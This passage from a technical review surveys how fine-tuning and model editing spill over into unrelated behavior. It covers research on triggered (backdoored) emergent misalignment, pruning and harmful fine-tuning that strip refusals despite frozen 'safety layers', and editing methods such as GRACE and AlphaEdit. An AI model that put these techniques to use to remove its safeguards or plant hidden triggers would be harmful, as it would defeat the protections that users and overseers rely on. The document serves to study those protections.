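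This is probably why adapters can learn so much with so few parameters, since the core already provides most of what they need. But an adapter that steers the core's existing representations also steers the ones that off-target inputs use, and the frozen layers above it process the change in both cases. Freezing the core therefore makes new and old skills share representations, and doesn't prevent a change made for one from affecting the other.

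### Updates that stayed narrow

Several of these experiments also produced updates with little or no measurable spillover, and their parameter counts don't explain why. The secure-code models in Betley and colleagues' controls were trained in much the same way as the insecure-code models, but on data that didn't push them to change their answers to unrelated questions.

Adding other data can have the same effect. Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into the training of their false-fact models. One unrelated sample for every ten training samples weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts of each, the automated investigator could no longer reliably identify the topic in any setting. A constant push toward the training topic raises the loss on the added text, so the update must fit the facts more selectively. Similarly, Betley and colleagues report that Wang and coauthors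 found emergent misalignment only when insecure code made up at least 75% of the training examples. Ordinary chat tuning, which covers many topics by design, left few or no detectable traces.

These remedies can also interfere with learning. In the smallest Llama model, the first bit of added text removed the traces, but the model also learned the false facts less well. This effect was smaller in the other two models. The added text also protects only against changes that affect it, and Minder and colleagues say they can't rule out other remaining problems.

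Sparse memory finetuning restricts the update through the model rather than through the data. The edited slots don't affect inputs that don't read them, so the training data doesn't need examples of those inputs, although choosing which slots to edit still requires background text. LoRA, prefixes and steering vectors don't have this property, so they stay narrow only if training happens to find values that have little effect on other inputs.

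An update can also have broad effects that ordinary tests miss. Betley and colleagues trained some models to be misaligned only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a specific word. Without the trigger, these models show none of the misalignment, so their average spillover on an ordinary test set would be close to zero. Their worst-case behavior is still as bad as that of a model that is misaligned without a trigger.

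## Freezing the weights that seem to carry a behavior

Sparse memory finetuning limits spillover by choosing which weights to train. Developers could instead find the weights responsible for a behavior they want to keep, such as refusing harmful requests, freeze only those, and train the rest. This works only if the behavior is localized in particular weights and freezing them preserves it. The evidence for the second condition is much weaker than for the first.

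### Four ways to locate a behavior

The most direct method is ablation, in which experimenters set some weights to zero and check what the model can no longer do. Testing billions of weights one at a time is impractical, so researchers estimate the result with pruning scores, which come from work on shrinking models. If $L$ is the model's loss on examples of the behavior, the SNIP score of a weight $W_{ij}$ is

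$$\left|\,W_{ij}\cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|.$$

This is a first-order estimate of how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. The Wanda score needs no gradient and multiplies the size of the weight by the overall size of its input activations.

A weight that scores high for one behavior may also serve others. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) scored the weights of Llama2-7B-chat by how much they matter for refusals. Removing the top scorers destroyed the refusals, but it also cut average accuracy on six ordinary benchmarks from 0.58 to about 0.35. They also isolated a set of under 3% of the weights that matters much more for refusals than for ordinary tasks. Removing that set raised the share of harmful test requests the model answered from zero to over 90%, while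 accuracy stayed above 0.5.

In grafting, experimenters copy a few weights from a fine-tuned model into the original and check whether the original gains the new skill. This can show that changing those weights is enough to add the skill, whereas ablation can show that the model needs certain weights as it stands.

Causal tracing locates information in activations instead of weights. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. A third run keeps the noise but restores the clean activations at one token position in a few adjacent layers. If the probability recovers, those activations carried information about the answer.

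Different methods can identify different layers in the same model. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that its method found entirely different safety-related layers in Llama-2-chat from those Zhao and coauthors found by pruning whole layers. The direction of a layer's effect also matters. *SLDR* (2026) separates layers that increase refusals when strengthened from layers that reduce them, a distinction earlier criteria did not explicitly record.

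Chindemi and Grewe argue that a set of weights can take part in a computation without being its identifiable location. For the set to count as the location, removing it should impair that function and leave others mostly intact across different contexts. Even a set that passes this test might not be worth freezing, because the test doesn't show what happens when training changes the rest of the model.

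### A skill in 0.01% of the weights

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, give the strongest evidence that a skill can have a small location. They fine-tuned all the weights of RoBERTa-base on text classification tasks, then built a grafted model:

$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \gamma \odot \theta_{\text{ft}} + (1-\gamma)\odot\theta_{\text{pre}}$$

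In the grafted model, the mask $\gamma$ has a 1 for each weight that takes its fine-tuned value and a 0 for each weight that keeps its original value. Choosing the weights that changed most during fine-tuning worked poorly, so the mask was trained to keep the task loss low. Grafting at most 0.01% of the weights (fewer than 8,500) recovered at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy on every task in the larger-data setting. On QNLI, the question-answer matching task, the grafted model scored 84.7%, compared with 88.0% for the fully fine-tuned model.

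Panigrahi and colleagues also went back to the original model and trained only the weights in the located region, freezing the rest. The retrained model reached 87.4% on QNLI, so the skill can be learned well within the region where full training put it. This score was similar to the graft's, but the retrained model generalized less well. On SNLI, a related task about whether one statement follows from another, it scored 66.4%, while the graft scored 80.1%.

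Their results for biases are more discouraging for targeted freezing. Copying only the biases from the fully fine-tuned model transferred little of the skill, which suggests that full training put the skill elsewhere. Yet training only the biases reached 87.8% on QNLI, so restricted training could put the skill in the biases instead. Freezing the located weights would therefore not stop a model from learning the skill.

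Localization also depends on how the model was trained. The main experiments used plain gradient descent. After training on a single task with AdamW, no sparse region gave a good graft unless a penalty had kept the total weight movement small. When the model was trained on eight tasks together, sparse regions appeared even with AdamW.

In the eight-task model, the regions for any two tasks shared between 7% and 43% of their weights, although Panigrahi and colleagues describe the regions for different tasks as almost disjoint. Random regions this small would share almost none. Training one task's region would therefore change some of the weights that other tasks use.

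They also tried to protect old skills. When they trained a model on QNLI and then on two other tasks in the ordinary way, its QNLI accuracy fell from 88.0% to 67.5%. When each new task could change only weights in its own region that no earlier region used, QNLI accuracy was still 86.5%. But the method also resets weights at test time, so each task runs with only its own region and those of earlier tasks in place. Part of the protection therefore comes from knowing which task an input belongs to, which makes the method a kind of gate.

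### Locating a fact and editing it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the best place to edit a fact is where tracing locates it. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and traced each one through the model's 28 layers. They then edited each fact separately at each of nine layers with ROME, which makes a rank-1 change to one feed-forward matrix. They measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise.

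Tracing effects were a poor guide to where edits would succeed. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These figures partly reflect how easy the edits were. ROME scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance in its scores may come from the gap between the last layer and the others, leaving little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues report similar results with other editing methods, models and measures of success. They did find that success correlated with tracing for one kind of edit, which trains the model to give the correct answer from a noisy prompt and so closely matches what tracing measures. Even then,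 always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

Because edits succeed at almost every layer, freezing only the layer where tracing finds a fact would leave many others where a change could override it. Hase and colleagues didn't test freezing, but their results give little reason to expect that freezing one layer would protect the fact.

### A three-step circuit

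Freezing the right weights can fail, as we can see in a toy model that refuses harmful requests in three steps. Let $s$ be 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one.

1. The early step passes on $u = a\,s$, with $a = 1$.
2. The middle step computes $v = \max(0,\ 2u-1)$.
3. The late step refuses if $c\,v > 0.5$, with $c = 1$.

The model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. If an experimenter ablates the middle step, $v$ is always 0 and the model never refuses, so the middle step looks like the location of refusal. Suppose the developer freezes it and lets training change $a$ and $c$. On a harmful request:

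| Weights after training | $u$ | $v$ | $c\,v$ | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 1$, $c = 1$ (no change) | 1 | 1 | 1 | Refuses |
| $a = 0.4$, $c = 1$ | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | Complies |
| $a = 1$, $c = 0.4$ | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | Complies |

The middle step computes the same function of $u$ in every row. When $a$ falls to 0.4, the middle step receives an input too small to trigger it. When $c$ falls to 0.4, the middle step still detects the harmful request, but the late step no longer responds to its signal.

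If a model computes $h(g(e(x)))$ and only $g$ is frozen, $g$ still maps each input to the same output, but training can change its input $e(x)$. Freezing both $e$ and $g$ fixes $g(e(x))$ for every $x$, but training can still change how $h$ uses it. In transformers, residual connections also let new signals reach later layers without passing through the frozen computation.

Something like this seems to happen in real models. Chindemi and Grewe cite a 2024 study by Kotha and coauthors in which fine-tuning suppressed some of a language model's abilities, and translating the prompts into other languages partly restored them. This suggests that the model still had the abilities but no longer used them on the original prompts.

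### Two results on frozen safety weights

Losing refusals after training on harmless instructions is a form of spillover. Wei and colleagues tested whether freezing prevents this by fine-tuning Llama2-7B-chat on 10, 50 or 100 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions, while freezing the weights with the highest safety scores. They then counted how many of 100 harmful requests got a response without a refusal:

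| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing helped noticeably with 10 examples, but with 100 examples even freezing two thirds of the weights made little difference. Wei and colleagues think fine-tuning may create new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism, though they didn't look for them directly.

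Li and colleagues froze whole layers instead. They compared the model's internal vectors for harmful and ordinary questions and found that they begin to diverge in the middle layers. To choose which layers to freeze, they scaled up the weights in different ranges of layers and counted how many of 721 harmless but dangerous-sounding questions the model then refused. For Llama-2-7b-chat, scaling layers 6 to 14 raised the count the most, from 169 to 297.

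They then fine-tuned four models while freezing these "safety layers". Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 ordinary examples with layers 6 to 12 frozen raised the share of 520 harmful requests it answered from 5.8% to 9.6%, compared with 44.4% when all the weights were trainable. The choice of layers mattered, since the share was 59.4% with layers 0 to 5 frozen and 37.3% with layers 13 to 31 frozen. Freezing the safety layers hardly changed scores on the training task, although *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) argues that freezing methods inherently limit how well a model can adapt.

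These results conflict less than they seem to, because both groups found that freezing scattered weights fails. When Li and colleagues froze the same proportion of the scattered weights that Wei and colleagues had identified, it barely helped (43.7% on Llama-3). The groups disagree about whether freezing a contiguous block of layers works better.

The strength of the fine-tuning also differed. With no weights frozen, Llama-2-7b-chat answered 94% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on Wei and colleagues' 100 harmless examples, but only 10.6% after fine-tuning on Li and colleagues' 1,000 ordinary examples. Differences in the groups' prompts and scoring rules probably don't explain such a large gap. So on this model, freezing had far less damage to prevent in Li and colleagues' ordinary-data test.

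Li and colleagues also mixed harmful examples into 1,000 ordinary ones. The table shows the share of harmful requests the models then answered:

| Harmful examples | Llama-2, all trainable | Llama-2, safety layers frozen | Phi-3, all trainable | Phi-3, safety layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26.0% | 7.9% | 59.4% | 8.1% |
| 100 | 53.7% | 25.6% | 90.7% | 23.3% |
| 200 | 93.5% | 68.3% | 98.8% | 78.8% |

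Freezing helped in every case, but with 200 harmful examples both models still answered most harmful requests. These runs also used a learning rate 30 to 60 times lower than in the other tests of the same models.

### Tests on deliberately harmful data

In the most direct follow-up, *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) froze the published safety layers in Li and colleagues' four models and fine-tuned the models on 100 harmful examples with no ordinary data mixed in. The models refused more than 92% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and between 0% and 19% afterward. In all four, the results of freezing the safety layers were not distinguishable from those of a control that froze the same number of layers elsewhere. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier results to the data, saying that the earlier evaluation used backdoor or ordinary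 instructions. This description omits the harmful mixtures in the table above, which also show the protection weakening as harmful examples increase.

They also used their own method to locate refusal in six other models. After fine-tuning a model on harmful data, they ran it and the original on the same text and replaced its activations at one layer with the original's. This did little at earlier layers, but from a certain layer on it restored refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the change came at layer 15. This suggests that fine-tuning had done the damage in the earlier layers and that the later layers could still produce refusals if they received the right input.

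Lee and colleagues then started again from the original model, froze every layer from the bottom up to the measured depth (layers 0 to 17 in Llama), and repeated the training. This is like freezing the early and middle steps of the toy circuit while the late step stays trainable. Refusals still fell to 3% or less on all six models. For every prompt, the frozen layers gave the same activations as in the original model, so training could only change how the later layers used them. When Lee and colleagues measured the depth again in Llama, it had moved up to layers 27 and 28. Training damaged the located region when all the layers were trainable, but it damaged the layers above when that region was frozen.

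A related finding may explain why protecting a model's ability to recognize harmful requests isn't enough. A simple classifier trained on the original model's activations could still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones after the harmful training, though its original cutoff often no longer worked. Classifiers separated the prompts almost as well in three base models with no safety training. Li and colleagues had found no gap between harmful and ordinary questions in base models and concluded that safety training creates the ability to tell them apart. But they compared average angles between vectors, which can miss a difference that a trained classifier finds. If most of this ability comes from pretraining, safety training may mainly teach the model to act on it, and later layers can unlearn that while the recognition stays intact.

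Freezing specific directions in weight space, instead of layers, may not work either. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for directions specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models, using the weight changes that alignment or safety training had produced. They fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% math problems and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the update along the strongest of these directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did math accuracy. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness about as fast and hurt math less. Any training seems to have a large effect along the directions they found.

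In Li and colleagues' tests with ordinary data, losing refusals is a side effect of training, so restricting the weights might prevent it without stopping the model from learning its task. Lee and colleagues' tests use harmful data, and the training is meant to remove refusals, so freezing works only if no change to the remaining weights can remove them.

Freezing still had some effect in Lee and colleagues' tests. On all six models, a separate safety classifier rated fewer answers unsafe after training with the lower layers frozen, and many of the answers that didn't refuse included a legal or ethical warning. Freezing preserved refusals much better when there were very few harmful examples. Llama's refusals held with 10 but had collapsed by 25. When 5 of 100 training examples were harmful, the model kept refusing 74% to 92% of harmful requests and still learned its task, but with 15 harmful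 examples it refused 8% to 14%. Freezing could therefore protect a model when a customer's data contains a few harmful examples by accident, but not when a user can add more.

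## Methods that limit behavior instead of parameters

Freezing the weights that seem to carry a behavior fails when training can change how the rest of the model uses them. Developers can instead constrain the model's outputs. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, argue for constraining outputs because restricting which weights change doesn't restrict the network's input–output mapping.

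Four kinds of method directly limit changes to a model's input-output mapping. Gates apply an update only to inputs that match it. Projections remove the part of an update that would change the model's behavior on a list of reference inputs, while divergence penalties discourage such changes without forbidding them. Provable repair adds a patch proven to affect only one region of the input space. The protection each method gives depends on some condition other than training few parameters.

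### Gates that open only for matching inputs

SERAC, from Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, leaves the original model untouched and stores each edit as text, such as "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson". A trained classifier $g$ compares each new input $x$ with every stored edit $z_i$ and estimates the probability that the edit applies. If the highest probability is below 0.5, the original model $f$ answers. Otherwise a separate small model $h$ reads the best-matching edit $z_{i^*}$ together with the input and answers instead:

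$$\tilde f(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } \max_i g(z_i, x) < 0.5 \\ h(z_{i^*}, x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A closed gate returns the original model's output, so spillover occurs only when the gate opens by mistake. This happens more often on inputs that resemble the edit. In a question-answering test, the gate stayed closed on 99.6% of unrelated questions and 96.7% of closely related ones. In fact-checking, it stayed closed on 99.3% of unrelated claims but only 70.6% of closely related ones. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that small differences in numbers are part of the problem, since a classifier that compresses each sentence into one vector can barely distinguish "105,000 deaths" from "111,000 deaths". A slower classifier that reads the edit and the input together changed 7.4% of off-target answers, compared with 24.7% for the faster one.

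*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) puts the gate inside the model. At one chosen layer, GRACE keeps a list of entries, each with a key, a trained value and a radius. The key is the activation vector that entered the layer when the model got an input wrong. When a new input arrives, GRACE finds the key nearest to its activation vector, and if the distance is less than that key's radius, the stored value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise the frozen layer runs as usual.

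The radii change as edits arrive, so a later edit can alter the scope of an earlier one. Suppose the starting radius is 3, and a second edit arrives at distance 4 from the first key. If the two edits have different answers, GRACE sets both radii to 2, half the distance between them. A rephrasing of the first question at distance 2.5 from the first key, which used to get the corrected answer, may now get the old mistake. If the two edits have the same answer, GRACE enlarges the first radius to 6 and adds no entry. This keeps the codebook smaller but widens the gate. After 1,000 edits to a small question-answering model, GRACE needed 137 entries. The model's F1 score on its original questions fell from 0.72 to 0.69, while ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 0.56.

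*WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) copies one feed-forward matrix $W$ and trains only the copy $W'$. For an input with activations $a$ at that layer, a gate computes $\|a(W'-W)\|$, which is how much the layer's output would change if the model used the copy. The model uses the copy only if this value exceeds a threshold. An extra term in the training loss raises the value on the edited questions and lowers it on irrelevant text. The threshold is the smallest value that any stored edit produces, so one edit with a small value can lower the threshold for every input.

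The WISE paper compared methods after 1,000 edits to LLaMA-2-7B. Scores run from 0 to 1:

| Method | Edited questions | Rephrased questions | Unrelated questions unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME (rank-1 weight edits, no gate) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Defer (a gate modeled on SERAC) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| GRACE | 0.93 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

The perfect scores in the last column are less informative than they seem, because a gate that never opened would also score 1.00. GRACE's gate almost never opens for any wording except the original one. Unrelated questions are also an easy test, as SERAC's fact-checking results show. So a gate's protection depends on its accuracy near the edge of the edit's scope, where mistakes are most likely.

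### Projections that protect reference inputs

Projection methods change the update rather than deciding when to apply it. Orthogonal gradient descent, an early version, stores the gradient $g_0$ of the model's output at each reference input. It then subtracts from every training step $d$ the part that points along that gradient:

$$d' = d - \frac{d\cdot g_0}{g_0\cdot g_0}\,g_0$$

Since $d'\cdot g_0 = 0$, the step has no first-order effect on the reference input, as if the tangent kernel between the training input and the reference input were zero. In a nonlinear model, this holds only approximately because the gradients change during training.

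*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) avoids that approximation by working on one weight matrix at a time. Like earlier editing methods, it treats a feed-forward matrix $W$ as a lookup table. A question about a fact produces a key vector $k$, and the layer retrieves the value $Wk$. Adding $\Delta$ to the matrix changes that value by exactly $\Delta k$, however large $\Delta$ is. If $P$ projects onto the directions perpendicular to every reference key, then $\Delta P k_0 = 0$ for each reference key $k_0$, so adding $\Delta P$ to the matrix leaves the layer's output on those keys unchanged.

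For example, suppose a matrix has a single row and two-dimensional keys. The reference key is $(1, 0)$, so the projection removes the first coordinate. The developer wants the output at $(0.6, 0.8)$ to rise by 1. The smallest edit that does this is $(0.6, 0.8)$, but the projection forces the edit to be $(0, 1.25)$.

| Key | Change without projection | Change with projection |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8), the edited fact | 1 | 1 |
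| (1, 0), the reference | 0.6 | 0 |
| (0.96, 0.28), near the reference | 0.8 | 0.35 |
| (−0.8, 0.6), unlisted | 0 | 0.75 |

The projection leaves the reference's output unchanged, but the output for the third key, only 16 degrees away, still changes by 0.35. The last key had no spillover before the projection, but its output now changes by 0.75 because the edit can only use the one remaining direction. Projections, like frozen weights, can move spillover onto other inputs.

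Real reference sets are also too large for exact protection. Fang and colleagues use the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia facts, far more than the number of coordinates in each key. If the keys span every direction, no direction is perpendicular to all of them, and an exact projection would block every edit. AlphaEdit therefore treats a direction as free if the reference keys have only small components along it, meaning that its eigenvalue in $K_0K_0^\top$ is at most 0.01, where $K_0$ is the matrix of reference keys. The squared changes in the layer's output, summed over all reference keys, can then reach $0.01\,\|\Delta P\|^2$. This limit is tiny for one small edit, but it quadruples each time the total update doubles in size.

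*BetaEdit* (2026) measured AlphaEdit's leakage in Llama-3-8B. The leakage grew over 2,000 edits and was often larger than with MEMIT, which has no projection. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) describes AlphaEdit's guarantee as conditional on an exact null space, which a finite sample of keys can't provide.

Accuracy on neighboring facts also drops. After 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9% of the edited facts, but the share of neighboring facts on which the model still preferred the right answer fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. MEMIT did worse on both measures (65.7% and 51.6%, where chance is 50% on the second), so AlphaEdit's projection clearly helped. Still, the AlphaEdit abstract's claim that outputs on preserved knowledge remain unchanged applies at most to the sampled facts and their particular wordings. A projection's guarantee depends on how well its reference set covers the off-target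 inputs.

How well the approach works also depends on the architecture. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reproduced the main scores on the original models, but on Gemma-2 the edits succeeded only 45% of the time and the score on neighboring facts fell from 86% to 55%. Suresh and Hariharan suspect a normalization step that Gemma-2 applies after each feed-forward layer. That could explain the failed edits, but a later normalization can't disturb a fact whose layer output hasn't changed, so the loss on neighboring facts probably has another cause.

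### Penalties on divergence

A penalty lets training change the reference outputs, at a price. The most direct form adds to the training loss the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and updated models over a set of reference inputs $R$:

$$L_{\text{edit}}(\theta') + \lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{x\in R}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_{\theta'}(x)\big)\Big]$$

The reference inputs do not need correct answers, because the original model's outputs serve as the target. Mitchell and colleagues use the same quantity to test how much editing a chat model's opinions changes its replies on other topics.

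When the references leave no free direction, a projection permits no edit, but a penalty still permits a partial one. This happens in the example above if $(0, 1)$ is added as a second reference key. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the squared changes at both reference keys, the best edit is $(0.6, 0.8)/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$, the output at the edited key rises by 0.5 instead of the 1 it would rise without the penalty, and the outputs at the references change by 0.3 and 0.4 instead of 0.6 and 0.8. The edit is no more local than before, because the penalty halves the intended change along with the unwanted ones.

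A low average divergence limits the average change in behavior. By a standard inequality, an average divergence of 0.02 means an average total variation distance of at most 0.1. This bound still allows large changes on a few inputs, and it extends to future users only if their inputs resemble $R$. The protection therefore depends on the coverage of the reference set, as with projections, and on the strength of the penalty.

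MEMIT uses a penalty of this kind at the level of one layer. It minimizes the error on the new facts plus $\|\Delta K_0\|^2$, the squared change in the layer's output on the reference keys. Fang and colleagues argue that such methods give too much weight to the new facts.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is an older method that penalizes changes to weights, with a larger penalty for weights that earlier tasks depend on. It can be read as a rough approximation of a divergence penalty, because for small updates the divergence is approximately a quadratic function of the weight changes. EWC keeps only the terms for individual weights and drops the interactions between them, which can make the approximation much less accurate. For example, in a two-weight linear model with the reference input $(1, 1)$, raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the output unchanged, while raising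 both by 1 changes it by 2. EWC penalizes both updates equally.

In the WISE comparison, fine-tuning with EWC kept 76% of the edited answers after 1,000 edits but scored only 0.08 on unrelated questions. In GRACE's tests, EWC was slightly worse than plain fine-tuning at preserving the original skill on question answering (0.51 against 0.56) but better on classifying court cases (0.67 against 0.52).

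### Repair with a proof

Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, gives the strongest guarantee and applies to networks with ReLU units. A ReLU network is linear within each region of input space where the same units are active. REASSURE finds the region that contains a faulty input and corrects the output there by adding a small patch network, leaving the original weights unchanged.

Their running example has two inputs between 0 and 1, and its output should stay between 0 and 2:

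$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+2x_2-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-x_2)$$

At $(0.9, 0.9)$ the output is 2.6. Both units are on there, and throughout that region the network computes $3x_1+x_2-1$. The repair then takes three steps:

1. A linear program finds the smallest linear correction that brings the whole region within the limits, which here is $p(x) = -\tfrac12 x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2$. The output at $(0.9, 0.9)$ becomes 1.7, and the highest output in the region falls from 3 to 2.
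2. A support network $g(x)$ outputs 1 inside the region and drops to 0 a short distance outside it. A parameter $\gamma$ controls how steep the drop is.
3. The patch combines the two as $\mathrm{ReLU}(p+g-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-p+g-1)$. Where $g = 1$ this equals $p$, and where $g = 0$ it is zero, because $p$ is never larger than 1 in size.

With $\gamma = 10$, the output at $(0.3, 0.9)$ stays at exactly 1.1. The point $(0.42, 0.9)$ is also outside the region but very close to its edge, and its output drops slightly, from 1.22 to 1.16.

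Fu and Li prove that for a large enough $\gamma$, the repair doesn't change outputs in regions that don't touch the repaired one. Neighboring regions that met the specification still meet it afterward, though their outputs may shift a little. These guarantees hold for every input to the particular network that the developer is repairing, and the method works on any ReLU network. The universality theorems for prompts give no such guarantee about a deployed core.

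The method is hard to scale to large networks because each region can have as many boundaries as the network has units, and every boundary adds constraints to the linear program. Fu and Li repaired a digit classifier with 512 hidden units and an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 125. In the aircraft network they fixed 87 faulty regions without breaking any of the 79 correct ones they checked, while a competing method broke up to 8% of them.

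For an image classifier with about 60 million parameters, the patch was attached near the end of the network, so the proof covers the vectors that enter the late layers rather than the images themselves. Two images that look very different can produce vectors in the same region, and the patch will then change the outputs for both. In practice, the average change on validation images was tiny, but accuracy fell from 83.1% to 81.3% after 50 repairs.

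The theorem doesn't cover transformer language models, because the softmax in attention means they aren't piecewise linear. A developer could patch a ReLU network at the end of a transformer, but would again lose the guarantee about inputs. For now, the proof applies only to small, piecewise linear networks.

### Side effects that fact-editing tests miss

Much of the evidence about gates and projections comes from tests on edited facts, and several of these tests are too easy. The standard benchmark, CounterFact, relies on neighbourhood prompts. For example, after an edit that changes one French speaker's mother tongue to English, it tests whether the model still gives the correct native language for another, such as Montesquieu.

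*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier et al., 2023) puts the edited statement in front of a test question about someone else, so the model reads that one person's mother tongue is English just before it has to complete "The native language of Montesquieu is". The resulting test, CounterFact+, exposed side effects that the original test had missed. An edit may look local only because the test question contains nothing that triggers it. Real conversations often contain such triggers, since someone who asks about an edited fact is likely to ask about related ones next.

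Scores for the edits themselves can also be too high. Many tests use teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct answer one token at a time and checks each next prediction. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) used ordinary generation instead, where an early mistake carries over into the rest of the answer. Every method scored lower, and the weak ones fell the most. Suresh and Hariharan tested AlphaEdit and matched its published scores on measures that compare probabilities. But the edited models often generated incoherent text, for reasons they couldn't find, so a model can pass the usual locality test and still write badly.

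### Thousands of edits in a row

Approximate protection matters more as edits pile up. AlphaEdit's original paper stopped at 3,000 edits, and Suresh and Hariharan continued to 10,000. Up to 3,000, performance was stable, as reported. On Llama-3-8B, it began to fall at around 5,000:

- The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by the end.
- BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a text, went from above 0.8 to below 0.1.
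- XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that merely sound dangerous, dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits.

None of the edits had anything to do with refusals, so the last result is spillover of the kind that safety teams worry about.

Suresh and Hariharan also report results in the same study that are harder to interpret. At 5,000 edits, all four models they tested preferred the new fact to the old one only about half the time, but by 10,000, GPT-J was back at 98%. Accumulated damage shouldn't go away on its own, and they leave open whether the recovery is real or an artifact of the evaluation.

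*MEMOIR* (2025) reports a much more complete failure, with AlphaEdit scoring 0.02 or less on every measure after 7,000 edits to a Llama-3 model. It tested gates as well, along with its own method, which stores edits in a separate memory. After 15,000 edits:

| Method | Edited questions | Rephrased questions | Unrelated questions unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| GRACE | 0.99 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
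| WISE | 0.43 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| MEMOIR | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

When a projection becomes less effective over a long sequence of edits, the damage reaches everything that uses the edited matrix, whereas a gated method preserves unrelated answers but gradually stops delivering the edits. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern for gated methods in models that also process images. Locality scores made GRACE and WISE look stable over 250 edits, but their success on the edits themselves declined. WISE did about equally badly on early and recent edits, which suggests that the edits interfered with each other, since forgetting would have affected the early ones most.

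Newer weight-editing methods may remain stable over more edits. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) tested a sequential method designed to give the same result as one large batch. The method kept general language ability and the size of the edited weights roughly stable over 10,000 edits, while methods that only penalize disturbing earlier edits could still deteriorate after a few thousand. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) studied lifelong normalization, which rescales each edit using running statistics from the sequence. This made successive updates nearly perpendicular and kept their size bounded, which is desirable given the leakage formula above. Performance collapsed immediately when the normalization was removed. *HiEdit* (2026) chooses different layers for different facts and shows examples of correct answers after 20,000 edits where rival methods break down, but a few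 selected examples are weak evidence.

### When a change should spread

An edit can also be too local. If a model learns that the UK has a new prime minister, its answer to "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" should change as well. Mitchell and colleagues include such consequences in the edit's scope, but their classifier recognized them less reliably than rephrasings, identifying 98.5% of the easy cases and 85.5% of the hard ones. GRACE is not designed to update these related answers. Hartvigsen and colleagues give the example of changing the latest pandemic in the US from swine flu to COVID, which does not change the model's answer about the second-to-last pandemic.

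Cohen and coauthors named these consequences ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) and built a benchmark, RippleEdits, to test whether an edit changes the related facts it should and leaves the rest unchanged. If an edit gives someone a new spouse, the model should also update the birthplace of that person's spouse and apply the change when a question uses the person's other name, but the person's own birthplace should stay the same. Cohen and coauthors found that prominent editing methods often failed to make the related changes. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), the models did worst on questions that combine two facts, and other work found that performance keeps falling as questions require more steps.

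The best method on RippleEdits stated the new fact in the prompt and left all the weights frozen. The effects of such an update spread as one would want, because the model can combine the fact with what it already knows. This works only if the model is good at using its prompt. When Mitchell and colleagues gave the retrieved edit to their base model, a T5 with 770 million parameters, it answered only 28% of their harder questions correctly, against 91% with SERAC's own small model.

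A reference set can keep an edit from spreading to its consequences. AlphaEdit draws its 100,000 protected facts from Wikipedia at random, so the sample may well include a consequence that the edit ought to change, and the projection will then preserve the outdated answer. A divergence penalty has the same problem because it uses the original model's answers as the target. The developer would first have to work out the consequences and remove them from the reference set. *ChainEdit* (2025) tries to do part of this by using logical rules to derive the connected facts.

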